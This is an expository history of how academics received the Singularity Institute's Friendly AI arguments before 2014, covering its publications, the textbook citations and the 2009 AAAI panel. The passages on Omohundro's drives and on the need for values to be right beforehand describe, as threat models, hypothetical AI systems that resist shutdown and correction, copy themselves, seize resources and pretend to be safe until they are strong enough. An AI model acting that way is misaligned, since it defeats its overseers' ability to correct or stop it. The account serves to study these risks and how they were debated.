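# How academics received the Singularity Institute and its Friendly AI writing before 2014

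## The Singularity Institute and its argument, 2000 to 2013

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American nonprofit which argued, through the 2000s and early 2010s, that machines smarter than people would be dangerous unless their designers gave them human values from the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on artificial intelligence (AI), founded it in 2000 with funding from Brian and Sabine Atkins. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. Up to the end of that year, university AI researchers and philosophers often said nothing about its work, though some cited it, criticised it in writing or cooperated with the institute. A common explanation for the silence is that the institute's ties to transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death, kept credible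 academics away. Whether that is right depends partly on what the institute was and what it claimed.

### The organisation

The institute began with nearly the opposite aim. Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI, which he expected to be benevolent. Within about eight months he had begun to doubt that high intelligence brings benevolence, and he turned from how to build a powerful AI to how to build a safe one. The institute kept its name, which refers to the "technological singularity," a loose term for the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and history becomes hard to predict. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had made the term popular. Kurzweil dated the event to about 2045, but the institute gave no date.

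Yudkowsky held no degree and published mostly on the institute's own website, and both facts bear on how academics received him. His early readers were people on mailing lists. The question-and-answer section of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a treatise of nearly book length, drew on questions he had heard on such lists over the years. The two endorsements at the front came from Ben Goertzel, then chief technology officer of Webmind, and K. Eric Drexler, chairman of the Foresight Institute and a writer on nanotechnology. Five years later the audience had not changed much, and the tie to transhumanism that critics pointed to was real. In June 2006 Yudkowsky sent a defense of a draft book chapter to SL4 (the list of his own circle), extropy-chat, the World Transhumanist Association's list and a list on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine able to reason and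 learn across most fields as people do. AGI is also the name of the small research community that set out to build such a machine.

In 2005 the institute began operating in Silicon Valley, and in 2006 it held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford University, with the university's cooperation and money from the investor Peter Thiel. The *San Francisco Chronicle* described the event as a coming-out party for transhumanism. The Summit then ran every year to 2012. Its speakers included eminent academics such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks in 2007, the philosopher David Chalmers in 2009, and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker in 2012. Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, spoke twice. But speaking at the Summit is weak evidence that someone agreed with the institute, or had even read its work. The science journalist John Horgan, for example, spoke in 2008 and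 the same year published an article dismissing the singularity as a religious vision.

The institute's income was modest. In 2009 it received $432,139 in gifts and $194,686 from its conference. That year it paid Yudkowsky $95,550 (a payroll error had moved a month's salary into the wrong year) and its president, Michael Vassar, $52,083. By 2011 its offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley. It also founded the discussion site LessWrong and brought in outsiders for short stays. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011) was written by an unaffiliated reader who grew curious about the institute's finances after reading about its Visiting Fellows Program and its "Rationality Boot Camp". Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), a short statement of the institute's case, that the institute was too small to do all the necessary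 research and hoped to get others started. Three of the people named on the title page were Visiting Fellows.

In December 2012 the institute sold its name, its web domain and the Summit to the organisation behind Singularity University, a separate venture. The institute renamed itself MIRI the following month.

### The argument, step by step

Before 2010, a reader who wanted the whole argument had to assemble it from several texts of different kinds. Muehlhauser and Helm, both on the institute's staff, later summarized it in a couple of sentences, saying that a self-improving AI could become so powerful that nobody could stop it from achieving its goals, and that the result could be disastrous if those goals differed from ours. This summary contains four claims: intelligence and goals are separate; most goals give a capable machine reasons to gather resources and resist change; self-improvement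 may be fast; and the machine's values therefore have to be right beforehand.

The Singularity Institute called a machine with the right values "Friendly", with a capital letter. In 2001 Yudkowsky defined Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition concerns behaviour and does not require the machine to have friendly feelings. It also covers every AI above that level of ability, however far above, so he ruled out any safety measure that works only while the AI is fairly stupid or believes something false.

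**Intelligence and goals.** *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky's chapter in an Oxford University Press volume, contains the fullest early case for treating intelligence and goals as separate. Of these texts, it is the closest to an ordinary academic publication. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) asked the reader to picture a map of all possible minds, where humans occupy a tiny circle and two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. People predict other minds by imagining themselves in the other's place, he argued, which works on humans because humans are so alike, but there is no reason to expect it to work on other kinds of minds. He called the resulting mistake the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake, after the argument that because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of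 cities, the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. The argument leaves out the premise that the superintelligence would want to bake them. Optimists and pessimists make the same mistake when they go from "AI could cure diseases" or "AI could wipe us out" to predicting that it will, without showing that it would have a motive.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this separation the orthogonality thesis in 2012. According to the thesis, a very capable mind *can* have almost any goal, but it does not follow that the minds engineers actually build will have bad ones. Someone who thinks that a sufficiently rational agent must see what is good and act on it will reject the thesis, but one can accept much of it without being very alarmed. The economist Bryan Caplan, for example, readily granted that AIs are not automatically nice when he answered a later, numbered version of the argument (Caplan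 2016).

The next step in the argument came from Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist with his own company, Self-Aware Systems. He was not on the institute's staff, but he spoke at its 2007 Summit, and the institute interviewed him that October (Self-Aware Systems, 2009). *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), published in the proceedings of the first AGI conference in February 2008, argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm. In his talk at that conference, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he used the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He said it would resist anyone who tried to unplug it, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources.

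His reasoning starts from economics. A system with circular preferences (Memphis over New York, New York over Chicago, Chicago over Memphis) will drive in circles and burn fuel for nothing. To avoid such waste an agent must act as if it had a utility function $U$, a number for each outcome, and chose the action $a$ that maximises expected utility:

$$\sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

where $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if it takes action $a$. Markets and natural selection punish only those irrationalities that some competitor is currently exploiting. A machine that can inspect and rewrite itself, Omohundro argued, has an incentive to remove all of them, as far as the cost allows.

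If this machine could replace $U$ with some other function $U'$, it would evaluate the change using $U$. A successor pursuing $U'$ would usually score worse on $U$ than one still pursuing $U$, so the machine declines the change and guards against other people making it. Shutdown would also score badly on $U$, since a chess robot can't win games without power, while extra energy, matter and computing time help with nearly any goal. The argument doesn't assume that the machine feels fear or ambition. Omohundro did allow for exceptions. For example, an agent in a conflict might gain by visibly adding a taste for revenge to its own goals, because its threat to retaliate would then be credible. He credited this exception to Carl Shulman, who later co-authored the institute's 2010 statement.

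Omohundro called these drives tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so he was not predicting that every AI would behave this way. The theorem describes how a perfectly coherent agent would behave, and a reader could accept it and still doubt that real systems would come close to that ideal.

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines would design still better ones, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". A "hard takeoff" is a version of this that runs its course within hours or days, leaving little time to correct mistakes. The 2001 treatise already listed reasons to expect a fast takeoff: self-improvement, added hardware, and transistors that switch far faster than neurons fire.

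In the 2008 chapter Yudkowsky leaned on an analogy with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. They stacked layers of uranium and graphite slowly and steadily. Somewhere between layers 56 and 57 the average number of new fissions that each fission set off, written $k$, passed 1, and the pile could sustain a chain reaction. The same arithmetic would apply to improvements in an AI. If each one leads on average to $k$ more, with $k$ below 1, the total is

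$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

which for $k = 0.9994$ comes to about 1,667 improvements, after which the process dies out. At $k = 1.0006$ the sum has no limit. A tiny difference in the cause makes an enormous difference in the result, and slow progress by human researchers beforehand tells you very little about the pace afterwards.

This answers the objection that AI will be slow because AI research is slow, but it gives no reason to think that $k$ would exceed 1, or would stay above 1 once the easy improvements had run out. The institute later acknowledged this. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues named diminishing returns as a pressure against rapid improvement, and judged the rate of improvement hard to estimate but probably high. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" as a set of open questions and proposed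 writing down each side's assumptions as curves that could be tested against history. This was the least secure of the four steps, and by the end of the period Yudkowsky, its main proponent, was asking for research on it.

**Values beforehand.** Together, these three points imply that there may be no second try. Programmers can correct an AI while it is weaker than they are, but Yudkowsky argued that once it is stronger, it may resist correction and probably win. A faulty design can also appear to work while the AI is weak. For example, an AI trained to value smiling human faces could at first get smiles only by pleasing people. With enough power, it could fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiley faces, which would satisfy the trained criterion just as well. It would not recognize that the programmers had meant something else, because it would have only its code to guide it. Yudkowsky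 aimed this example at a published proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who objected. The 2010 statement added that an unsafe AI might deliberately imitate a safe one until it was strong enough to stop pretending.

The resistance to change that makes mistakes permanent also gave the institute hope, because an AI that started out with good goals would protect them through any number of rewrites. Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrated this with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want to kill people now. The engineering problem was to make sure that no rewrite damaged the AI's goals by accident, and Yudkowsky pointed to chip makers' use of formal proof to check designs with 155 million transistors. The phrase "provably friendly" described an AI whose safe behaviour a mathematical proof would establish before it ran. The guarantee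 the institute hoped for was somewhat narrower than the phrase suggests, and concerned what an AI is trying to do. Nobody can prove that the chess computer Deep Blue will beat Kasparov, but one can inspect the program and establish that it searches for winning positions.

### What the machine should want

The remaining question is what goal to give the AI. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed an answer in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which he presented as his current thinking. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. Yudkowsky says Fred's "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this idea to everybody. The AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster,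 were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agree.

The essay is more technical than its reputation as poetry suggests. Yudkowsky defined "spread" (how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wish is), "muddle" (how far it contradicts itself) and "distance" (how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are today). All three weaken the case for acting, and they weaken the case for causing an outcome more than the case for preventing one. If too much spread and muddle build up, a young AI should stop and call a programmer. The essay gives no method for the extrapolation, a step that Yudkowsky himself labelled "something complicated". He ranked the choice of goal below designing a goal system that keeps its target and does not wipe out humanity by default. He complained that people preferred arguing about goals because it was easier.

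The document is odd by academic standards. It opens with a joke about when its contents will go out of date, warns the reader to beware "lest Friendliness eat your soul", and assumes that "we", meaning a project the institute had yet to fund or staff, would finish a superintelligence before anyone careless did. The terms also kept changing. In June 2004 Yudkowsky was writing of "collective volition", and according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as it was published. A more conventional statement came only with Tarleton (2010), whose *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* presented the proposal as a contribution to machine ethics, the academic study of how to make machines act morally. He wrote that, instead of programming in one moral theory, developers should build a system that discovers what people would want on reflection.

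### Four kinds of response

"Academics ignored the institute" can mean several things, and people often run them together.

A researcher may not have known of the work. The 2001 treatise and the 2004 essay were files on a nonprofit's website, and somebody who followed AI journals and conferences had little occasion to come across them. Yudkowsky, for his part, wrote in the 2006 draft that, as far as he could tell, there were no major works on the topic for him to cite.

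Other researchers knew the work but didn't engage with it. They may have thought it was wrong, premature, or not part of their job, or they may not have wanted to be associated with it. This is the only response that the work's link to transhumanism could explain, and even here embarrassment is one of several possible motives.

A third possibility is that an academic cites the work without using it. Muehlhauser and Helm cite nine references for a single sentence about the danger of a powerful AI with the wrong goals, from Bill Joy's 2000 magazine essay to papers by Chalmers and by the institute's own people. Such lists are normal in academic writing and show readers who has written on a subject. But an outside academic who includes the 2008 chapter in one shows only that he or she had heard of it. A rough test of whether a paper uses a work is whether deleting the reference would require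 changing anything else in the paper.

Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, granted that the new theory improved on the institute's earlier guidelines because it no longer relied on undefined words such as "valid" and "good". He then listed its remaining faults, starting with its neglect of politics before the singularity. Although hostile, a critique like this is better evidence of engagement than many polite citations, because arguing with the work requires having read it.

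Anyone can look up citations and critiques of the Singularity Institute's work. But if a researcher never mentioned the work in print, one cannot tell from the published literature whether they were unaware of it or uninterested. Finding out requires a record of what they had read and thought of it, such as a letter, an interview or a remark to a colleague.

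## Textbooks, citations and the institute's own publications

For most of its first twelve years, the institute published very little where academics were likely to see it, which limited how much of its work they could cite.

### What there was to cite

A 2012 LessWrong post, *Three new papers on AI risk*, lists the institute's peer-reviewed publications. From 2000 to the end of 2011, its staff and research associates published five, none of them in a journal. Yudkowsky wrote four, including three chapters in edited books. One chapter was in a 2007 collection on AGI that Ben Goertzel co-edited, and two were in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Nick Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky's fourth paper and one by the associate Daniel Dewey appeared in the proceedings of the 2011 AGI conference.

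The list has even less on the danger of AI. The 2007 chapter is a theory of how general intelligence might be organised, and one of the 2008 chapters is about the biases people bring to judging global risks. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, on pages 308 to 345 of the 2008 book, is the only item on the list from before August 2011 that argued the institute's case. Yudkowsky had dated a draft 31 August 2006, so it took about two years to reach print. The refereeing may have been strict, but someone who kept up with the main AI journals would have seen none of these publications.

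According to the same post, 2012 would bring more peer-reviewed papers than all earlier years combined, with eight listed so far. Publishing delays pushed four of the eight into 2013, but four other papers replaced them, so the total in a later update was still eight. Staff wrote four of the final eight, and Kaj Sotala, whom the institute hired only late in the year, wrote or co-wrote three of those. Associates wrote the rest, including two by Bill Hibbard, who had written the hostile critique of collective volition in 2005. The first journal articles date from 2012, in journals such as *Topoi* and the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*.

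The institute's own count was much higher. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) gives a total of "30+ research papers" without explaining what was included. Only thirteen refereed papers had appeared by then, including those by associates, so most of the thirty must have been something else, largely reports that the institute issued itself. *AI risk bibliography (draft)*, for example, lists the institute as the publisher of the 2004 CEV essay. The institute explained in the newsletter that it had mostly been building a movement for twelve years and only now meant to turn to research.

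### Muehlhauser's push for journals

Luke Muehlhauser wanted the institute to publish in mainstream journals before he worked there. In March 2011 he was a blogger who had recently quit his IT job to write about Friendly AI. That month, in *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals*, he wrote that he had read about 80% of the literature on machine ethics, and that on the most important issues it had not caught up with where Yudkowsky was around 2001. He partly blamed the institute, which had not shared its ideas with the field "in their language, in their journals". He suggested that Gert-Jan Lokhorst, a researcher he admired, might never have heard of Yudkowsky, or might not have had time to risk on work that no journal had reviewed. He recommended better venues and more conventional vocabulary, and thought journal papers would also make the institute's views look "less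 cult-like".

His worked example was the CEV essay, which shows what a referee would have objected to. Philosophers already had a large literature on what Yudkowsky called Fred's "volition", under names like "informed desire", and would expect an author to pick one version of that vocabulary and cite the people who use it. The essay also used "spread" for uncertainty and "muddle" for inconsistency.

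One of his complaints is about more than wording. Fred wants the box only as a means to the diamond, so correcting his mistake doesn't change what he ultimately wants. But the essay also asks what people would want if they "had grown up farther together", and growing up differently could change their ultimate wants. Yudkowsky used "extrapolation" for both. A philosopher who accepts the first kind may well object to the second, and the essay gives no separate argument for it. Yudkowsky had long used his own vocabulary, and the glossary of his earlier *Creating Friendly AI* takes up about 46 pages.

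Muehlhauser also estimated that about two dozen works on designing an AI's goals so that it behaves ethically already existed in 2004, and he cited one from 1992. Yudkowsky nonetheless said in 2006 that he knew of no major works to cite, but he had a narrower topic in mind, since most machine ethics was not about machines smarter than people. Even so, the institute and academics neglected each other's work.

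A few weeks later Muehlhauser posted the opposing case in *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* (2011). He argued that articles on websites seemed to have had more attention and effect than journal articles, which took time and money and had to get past referees who disliked novelty. He also thought it was easier to influence established academics by working with them, as Carl Shulman was doing. One reader, who favoured journals himself, replied with a story that supports the point about websites. He had just read a dissertation from Rutgers, then among the top-ranked philosophy departments, on how to act when one is unsure what is right. Its introduction names Mill's *On Liberty*, Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and *Creating Friendly AI* as its three inspirations, and gives the most space to the last. So at least one academic philosopher had found a treatise on a nonprofit's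 website and built on it. But the reader told it as a funny story, which suggests that he rarely came across such things.

In a rare comparison of citation counts from the period, a reader in the same discussion reported that both of Yudkowsky's 2008 chapters had overtaken his much older web tutorial on Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, on Google Scholar. He gave no figures. If anything, the comparison suggests that print publication attracted more citations than the web. A raw count of citations to Yudkowsky would still be a poor measure of how academics received Friendly AI, because people could cite the tutorial or the chapter on biases without having any opinion about it.

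### The handbook chapter

Muehlhauser, who was the institute's executive director by November 2011, had advised would-be authors to find a co-author at a major university. Yudkowsky already had one, Bostrom at Oxford. The two wrote *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter for the *Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, which was about as respectable a venue as the institute reached in these years.

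The chapter opens with a bank that uses a machine-learning system to recommend mortgage applicants. The system cannot see applicants' race, yet its approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. If the system is a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to find out why, whereas a decision tree might let an auditor see that it relies on addresses in poor areas. The chapter then turns to general AI. The designer of a toaster can picture what will happen inside it, but Deep Blue's designers could not foresee its chess moves. A general AI would face situations that nobody had pictured, so checking its safety means checking "what the system is trying to do". This is the institute's argument about proof and goals, written in ordinary professional prose. The chapter goes on to discuss the moral status of machines and ends with superintelligence.

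Yudkowsky described how this came about in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), the edited transcript of an October 2013 meeting. Bostrom had received the invitation and contacted him. The chapter had to cover current machine ethics, whose problems Yudkowsky found "just not very interesting or complicated". He "really reached" for the bank example, considered it crude, and was surprised when something much like it happened.

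The chapter also came out too late to explain much about the period. The institute first expected it to be published in 2012, then in 2013. A copy with the name MIRI on it, which must therefore date from 2013 or later, is still marked as forthcoming.

### The strategy meeting of October 2013

Holden Karnofsky, who co-directed the charity evaluator GiveWell, had called that meeting because he and two friends kept telling each other that the institute's strategy was bad. The friends were Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser spoke for the institute. All five approved a summary of their disagreements, which MIRI (2014) then published.

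Steinhardt and Amodei are not typical academics, since they cared enough to spend a day on the subject, but the record gives their objections, which were technical. Both found it implausible that an AI would fill the universe with smiling faces instead of making people happy. Steinhardt thought that statistical methods could be very robust and that methods based on logic were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. Yudkowsky replied that a statistical guarantee holds only under conditions like those of the test, and that a machine that becomes superintelligent and rewrites itself no longer operates under those conditions.

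They spent much of the day discussing whether academics could help. Karnofsky thought academics lacked "cause neutrality", the habit of choosing problems by how much they matter, but he expected them to do well if something else brought them to the subject. He thought the problem was too hard for a small team trained by Yudkowsky and needed to become a field like string theory. Yudkowsky thought academics lacked several other things too. He said that people who invented theories of Friendly AI did not then try to break them, as anyone in computer security would. Steinhardt said that his adviser yelled at him for this failing, so some academics evidently had the skill. Amodei objected that the argument was circular, because so few people had taken up Friendly AI that there were not fifty good specialists to judge by. I find that objection hard to answer. Yudkowsky did not really try, and said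 that he trusted the observation more than any explanation of it.

They also disagreed about how to hand problems over to outside researchers. Amodei thought a clear description in English would be enough, since academics know how to formalise a problem once they understand it. Yudkowsky believed the institute had to get a problem 50% or even 80% solved before anyone outside would take it on. This explains the institute's interest in the "Löbian obstacle", a difficulty from mathematical logic that arises when a program tries to prove that a successor using the same axioms will reason soundly. He said the obstacle might not matter for AI at all, and that it was valuable because it was defined clearly enough for other people to work on. Steinhardt had heard him play it down several times and still assumed that the institute thought it had to be overcome. An academic who knew only the technical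 papers could easily have misunderstood what the institute was worried about.

Muehlhauser said that technical work interested academics much more than work on strategy did, and Paul Christiano had just given a talk at Harvard on mathematics that came out of one of the institute's workshops. Yudkowsky had lectured at MIT, where a conversation about proofs soon turned into the objection that our machine children should be free to go their own way. But the institute also had its own reasons to be cautious about engaging academics and publishing. Yudkowsky believed that the Foresight Institute had tried to engage academics on nanotechnology and failed, and Muehlhauser raised the worry that published research on Friendly AI could help somebody build an unsafe AGI.

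In another conversation in January 2014, which MIRI (2014) summarised, Steinhardt suggested that "cultural distance" might be a bigger problem than the difficulty of the ideas. He would have started from badly engineered software and the spread of autonomous systems. Muehlhauser had once drafted a paper along those lines, but some people were not excited about the framing.

### Russell and Norvig's textbook

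The institute had little in print, but it did surprisingly well in the standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. According to MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI*, 1,200 universities use the textbook. Section 26.3 of the third edition (2010) covers six risks of developing AI. Five of them, such as unemployment and the loss of accountability, get a paragraph or two each. The sixth, that success in AI might mean the end of the human race, gets three and a half pages, which is a small part of a book of more than 1,100 pages but much longer than the rest of the section.

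Russell and Norvig start with three ways an AI could do great harm. It could misjudge the state of the world, like a missile defence system that detects an attack that isn't happening and strikes back. It could have the wrong utility function. An AI told to minimise human suffering, for example, might kill everyone, since people find ways to suffer even in paradise. Or its learning could turn it into something nobody intended, which they consider the most serious risk and the only one unique to AI. Here they discuss Good's intelligence explosion, Asimov's laws of robotics and Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, then Omohundro's chess program and Marvin Minsky's suggestion that an AI working on a hard mathematical problem might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers.

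They credit Yudkowsky with the view that designers should build friendliness in from the start, while allowing for flaws in their designs and for a robot that learns and changes. "Thus the challenge is one of mechanism design", they write, and the task is to set up "a system of checks and balances" under which AI systems can evolve and stay friendly. Mechanism design is a branch of economics that looks for rules, such as those of an auction, under which agents pursuing their own interests produce the result the designer wants.

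An early reader complained that none of this is in Yudkowsky's writing. Another replied that an introductory book need not be exact about every term. But Russell and Norvig had discussed mechanism design for five pages earlier in the same book, so they presumably knew what the term meant.

The complaint is right about the 2008 chapter. Yudkowsky discusses there how a single AI can keep its goals intact while it rewrites itself, and he takes as his model the formal proofs that chip makers use. He asks designers to assume that the AI has absolute power, because a design is wrong if the AI would hurt people under that assumption. Checks and balances, by contrast, work by denying any one party absolute power. The sentence beginning "Thus" may be Russell and Norvig's own conclusion rather than a report of Yudkowsky's view, though a student would hardly notice the difference.

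They go on to argue that a fixed utility function will not do, because a powerful AI built in 1800 with the morals of its time would now be fighting to bring back slavery. This worry is close to the one behind CEV, but Yudkowsky's answer was to keep the goal fixed and define it by what people would want on reflection, so that what the AI does can change as that changes.

The citation is good evidence that Russell or Norvig had read the chapter, or at least knew its main claims. Norvig had also spoken at a Singularity Summit by then. It is weaker evidence that they agreed with Yudkowsky, since on the central engineering question they either misread him or departed from him without saying so. Without the reference, their case for danger would still rest on Good, Omohundro and Minsky, but their discussion of what to do about it would lose its starting point. Russell and Norvig did take the risk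 seriously, and in 2013 Russell organised a panel on the impacts of AI at a major conference. The figure of 1,200 universities indicates how many students could have seen Yudkowsky's name, but the passage is in chapter 26 of 27, and nobody knows how many courses got that far.

### Nilsson's history, and the citations that are missing

Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist and AI pioneer, also mentioned the institute in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, his history of the field. He wrote that it was formed in 2004 (it was formed in 2000) "to confront this urgent challenge, both the opportunity and the risk", but did not explain there what the risk was. He named Goertzel as director of research in a way that suggests Goertzel ran the institute. The line about opportunity and risk reads like the institute's description of itself, and Nilsson could have written the whole passage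 without reading any of its papers.

Yet the subject would have fitted his book. Elsewhere in it he lists things that critics think AI should not do, including warfare, surveillance, putting people out of work and dehumanising them. The list does not include pursuing the wrong goal. Because he was listing worries about AI, this omission is more informative than silence in an ordinary research paper. It still does not show what he thought, and he later answered interview questions on the subject by email.

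There was no reason to cite the institute in most AI papers. Someone improving a vision algorithm in 2009 would not have cited a chapter on global catastrophe, however much they admired it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky observed that machine-learning journals seldom covered even robustness against deliberate manipulation, a far more ordinary safety concern, and focused more on how algorithms scale up on larger computers. Showing neglect would require counting how many works on the ethics or long-term future of AI leave the institute out. Even that count would mean little for the years before 2008, when no refereed statement of the institute's case existed. Distaste for transhumanism may have kept some academics from citing the institute, but the shortage of anything to cite would have been enough to explain the lack of citations in those years.

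## The AI society's panel of 2008 and 2009

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading professional society of AI researchers, began a study of where AI might lead in the long run. Unlike most AI papers, such a study had reason to mention the institute. The panel thought the dangers the institute was warning about were unlikely. Its interim report of August 2009 is about as close as the profession came in these years to a collective statement on those dangers.

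### The panel

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then AAAI's president, commissioned the study and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, counting the two chairs. They included the machine-learning researchers Tom Mitchell and Andrew Ng, the roboticist Sebastian Thrun and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden.

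The panel's original assignment included the institute's subject. AAAI asked the panel to consider when AI might succeed and what would follow, including machines that surpass human intelligence, and to respond to worries about losing control of them. The instructions mention Good's intelligence explosion, Vinge's writings on the singularity and Asimov's laws of robotics.

The panel split into three groups. David McAllester chaired the group on the pace and control of AI, Milind Tambe the one on disruptive advances, and David Waltz the one on ethics and law. After several months of email and phone calls, 19 of the members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, on the California coast. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, and Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that they chose the place partly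 for its symbolism.

They then played down the comparison. The biologists had faced sudden advances in altering genes and a recent moratorium on research, whereas AI had progressed steadily, at a pace its researchers found somewhat disappointing. Some panelists thought the sense of urgency came from non-experts. The report's example is Kurzweil's book and forthcoming film, "The Singularity is Near".

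### The interim report

McAllester's group handled the questions that mattered most to the institute. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems".

They gave no argument for this, and no probabilities or dates. AAAI had listed Tambe's group under the title "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing", but the report's heading for that group is "Shorter-Term Challenges", which drops the reference to timing. The closest they came to a reason was the remark about disappointing progress, which Horvitz and Selman made only to explain why AI was less urgent than genetics had been in 1975. It would be a weak argument against an intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky had tried to answer it in his 2008 chapter with the story of Fermi's reactor.

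The same group nevertheless wanted more research. Its members broadly agreed on the value of methods for "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems" to minimise unexpected outcomes. This resembles the institute's hope for formal proof, though Yudkowsky wanted to verify a machine's goals rather than its range of behaviours. Some panelists also asked for a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and of the different forms it might take. Technical work could then show how likely each form was and what risks it carried.

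The group also recommended telling people and organisations about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", sharing the reasons why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to problems that people could act on sooner. The reassurance is in tension with the request for research, because if nobody had defined an intelligence explosion well enough to study its likelihood, it was too early to tell the public that the likelihood was low. Still, someone can find a vague prediction improbable and want it made precise. Members may also have wanted different things, since Horvitz and Selman credited the request for definitions only to "some panelists".

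Bill Hibbard, who had earlier criticized the institute, objected to the reassurance a year later. In *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (2010), he quoted the sentence about outreach and grouped it with Kurzweil's own attempts to calm people's fears, although the panel had counted Kurzweil among the sources of public anxiety.

The rest of the report covers nearer-term problems. The second group discussed using AI to protect privacy, building machines that can explain "their reasoning, goals, and uncertainties", and passing control smoothly between people and software. It also worried about malware that would study its victims for a long time before causing harm. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such attacks but wanted defensive research to start before any occurred. The third group considered who would be liable when an autonomous system caused unforeseen harm, and how people would respond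 to machines that display feelings they don't have.

### Whom the panel was answering

Horvitz and Selman described two kinds of radical view. Kurzweil "and others" expected a utopia, while a second group feared the "rise of intelligent machines". The chairs traced this fear to popular novels and films about robots that escape control. They wrote that both kinds of forecast frighten people because both involve radical change and often a loss of control.

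The institute doesn't fit either description well. It expected catastrophe by default, but from a machine competently pursuing a badly chosen goal, not from one that rebels. Its case also rested on the idea that intelligence and goals are separate, and on Omohundro's drives, but the report discusses neither. The panel's scepticism therefore counts against the institute's conclusion and its view that self-improvement may be fast, but doesn't address the rest of the argument.

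Horvitz and Selman's report does not mention the institute, Yudkowsky or Friendly AI. This is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks, because the report is short, has no bibliography, and also leaves out Good and Vinge, both of whom AAAI had named in its instructions. The panel could have read the 2008 chapter without mentioning it. Machine ethics researchers were missing from the discussion too. Wallach and Allen (2009), who had written a book on artificial moral agents, noted in their blog post *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that nobody from that community was at Asilomar, even though one of the three groups dealt with ethics. Since machine ethics was an academic field, a preference for established AI researchers explains both absences without assuming any objection to transhumanism.

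The chairs had films and novels in mind when they wrote about fears of AI, and the omission shows that they saw no need to reply separately to a written argument for the same fear. Some academics may have grouped the institute with Kurzweil, but the report is not evidence that this panel did.

"Overall skepticism" also covered a wide range of opinion. In *The Singularity*, a post on his computer science blog, Lance Fortnow (2009) described a conversation with McAllester, who had chaired the sceptical group. McAllester would not commit to a date, but he said the singularity could come within a couple of decades and would definitely come eventually. He expected computers that people can easily converse with, and then an "AI chain reaction", in which a computer builds a better version of itself and the process repeats. Fortnow disagreed because he thought people reason in ways no computer can.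 When someone later emailed McAllester to ask whether the panel had shared its reasons with the public, he replied that many people had supported the wording. He himself thought a chain reaction in the next few decades should not be dismissed, and he was trying his hardest to make it happen. He plainly did not share the institute's alarm, but his view of the chain reaction, the step of the institute's argument that was hardest to defend, was closer to Yudkowsky's than to that of his own group's report.

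### Horvitz and Halevy in the press

Newspapers covered the panel before its report came out, and gave nearly the opposite impression of it. *The New York Times* put the story on its front page on 26 July 2009 under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". Fortnow thought it read like bad science fiction. The Week's digest of the coverage, *When robots outsmart us*, portrayed AAAI as considering limits on technology that could "run amok", such as autonomous killing drones. Someone who read only the press coverage would have thought the profession was beginning to agree with the institute.

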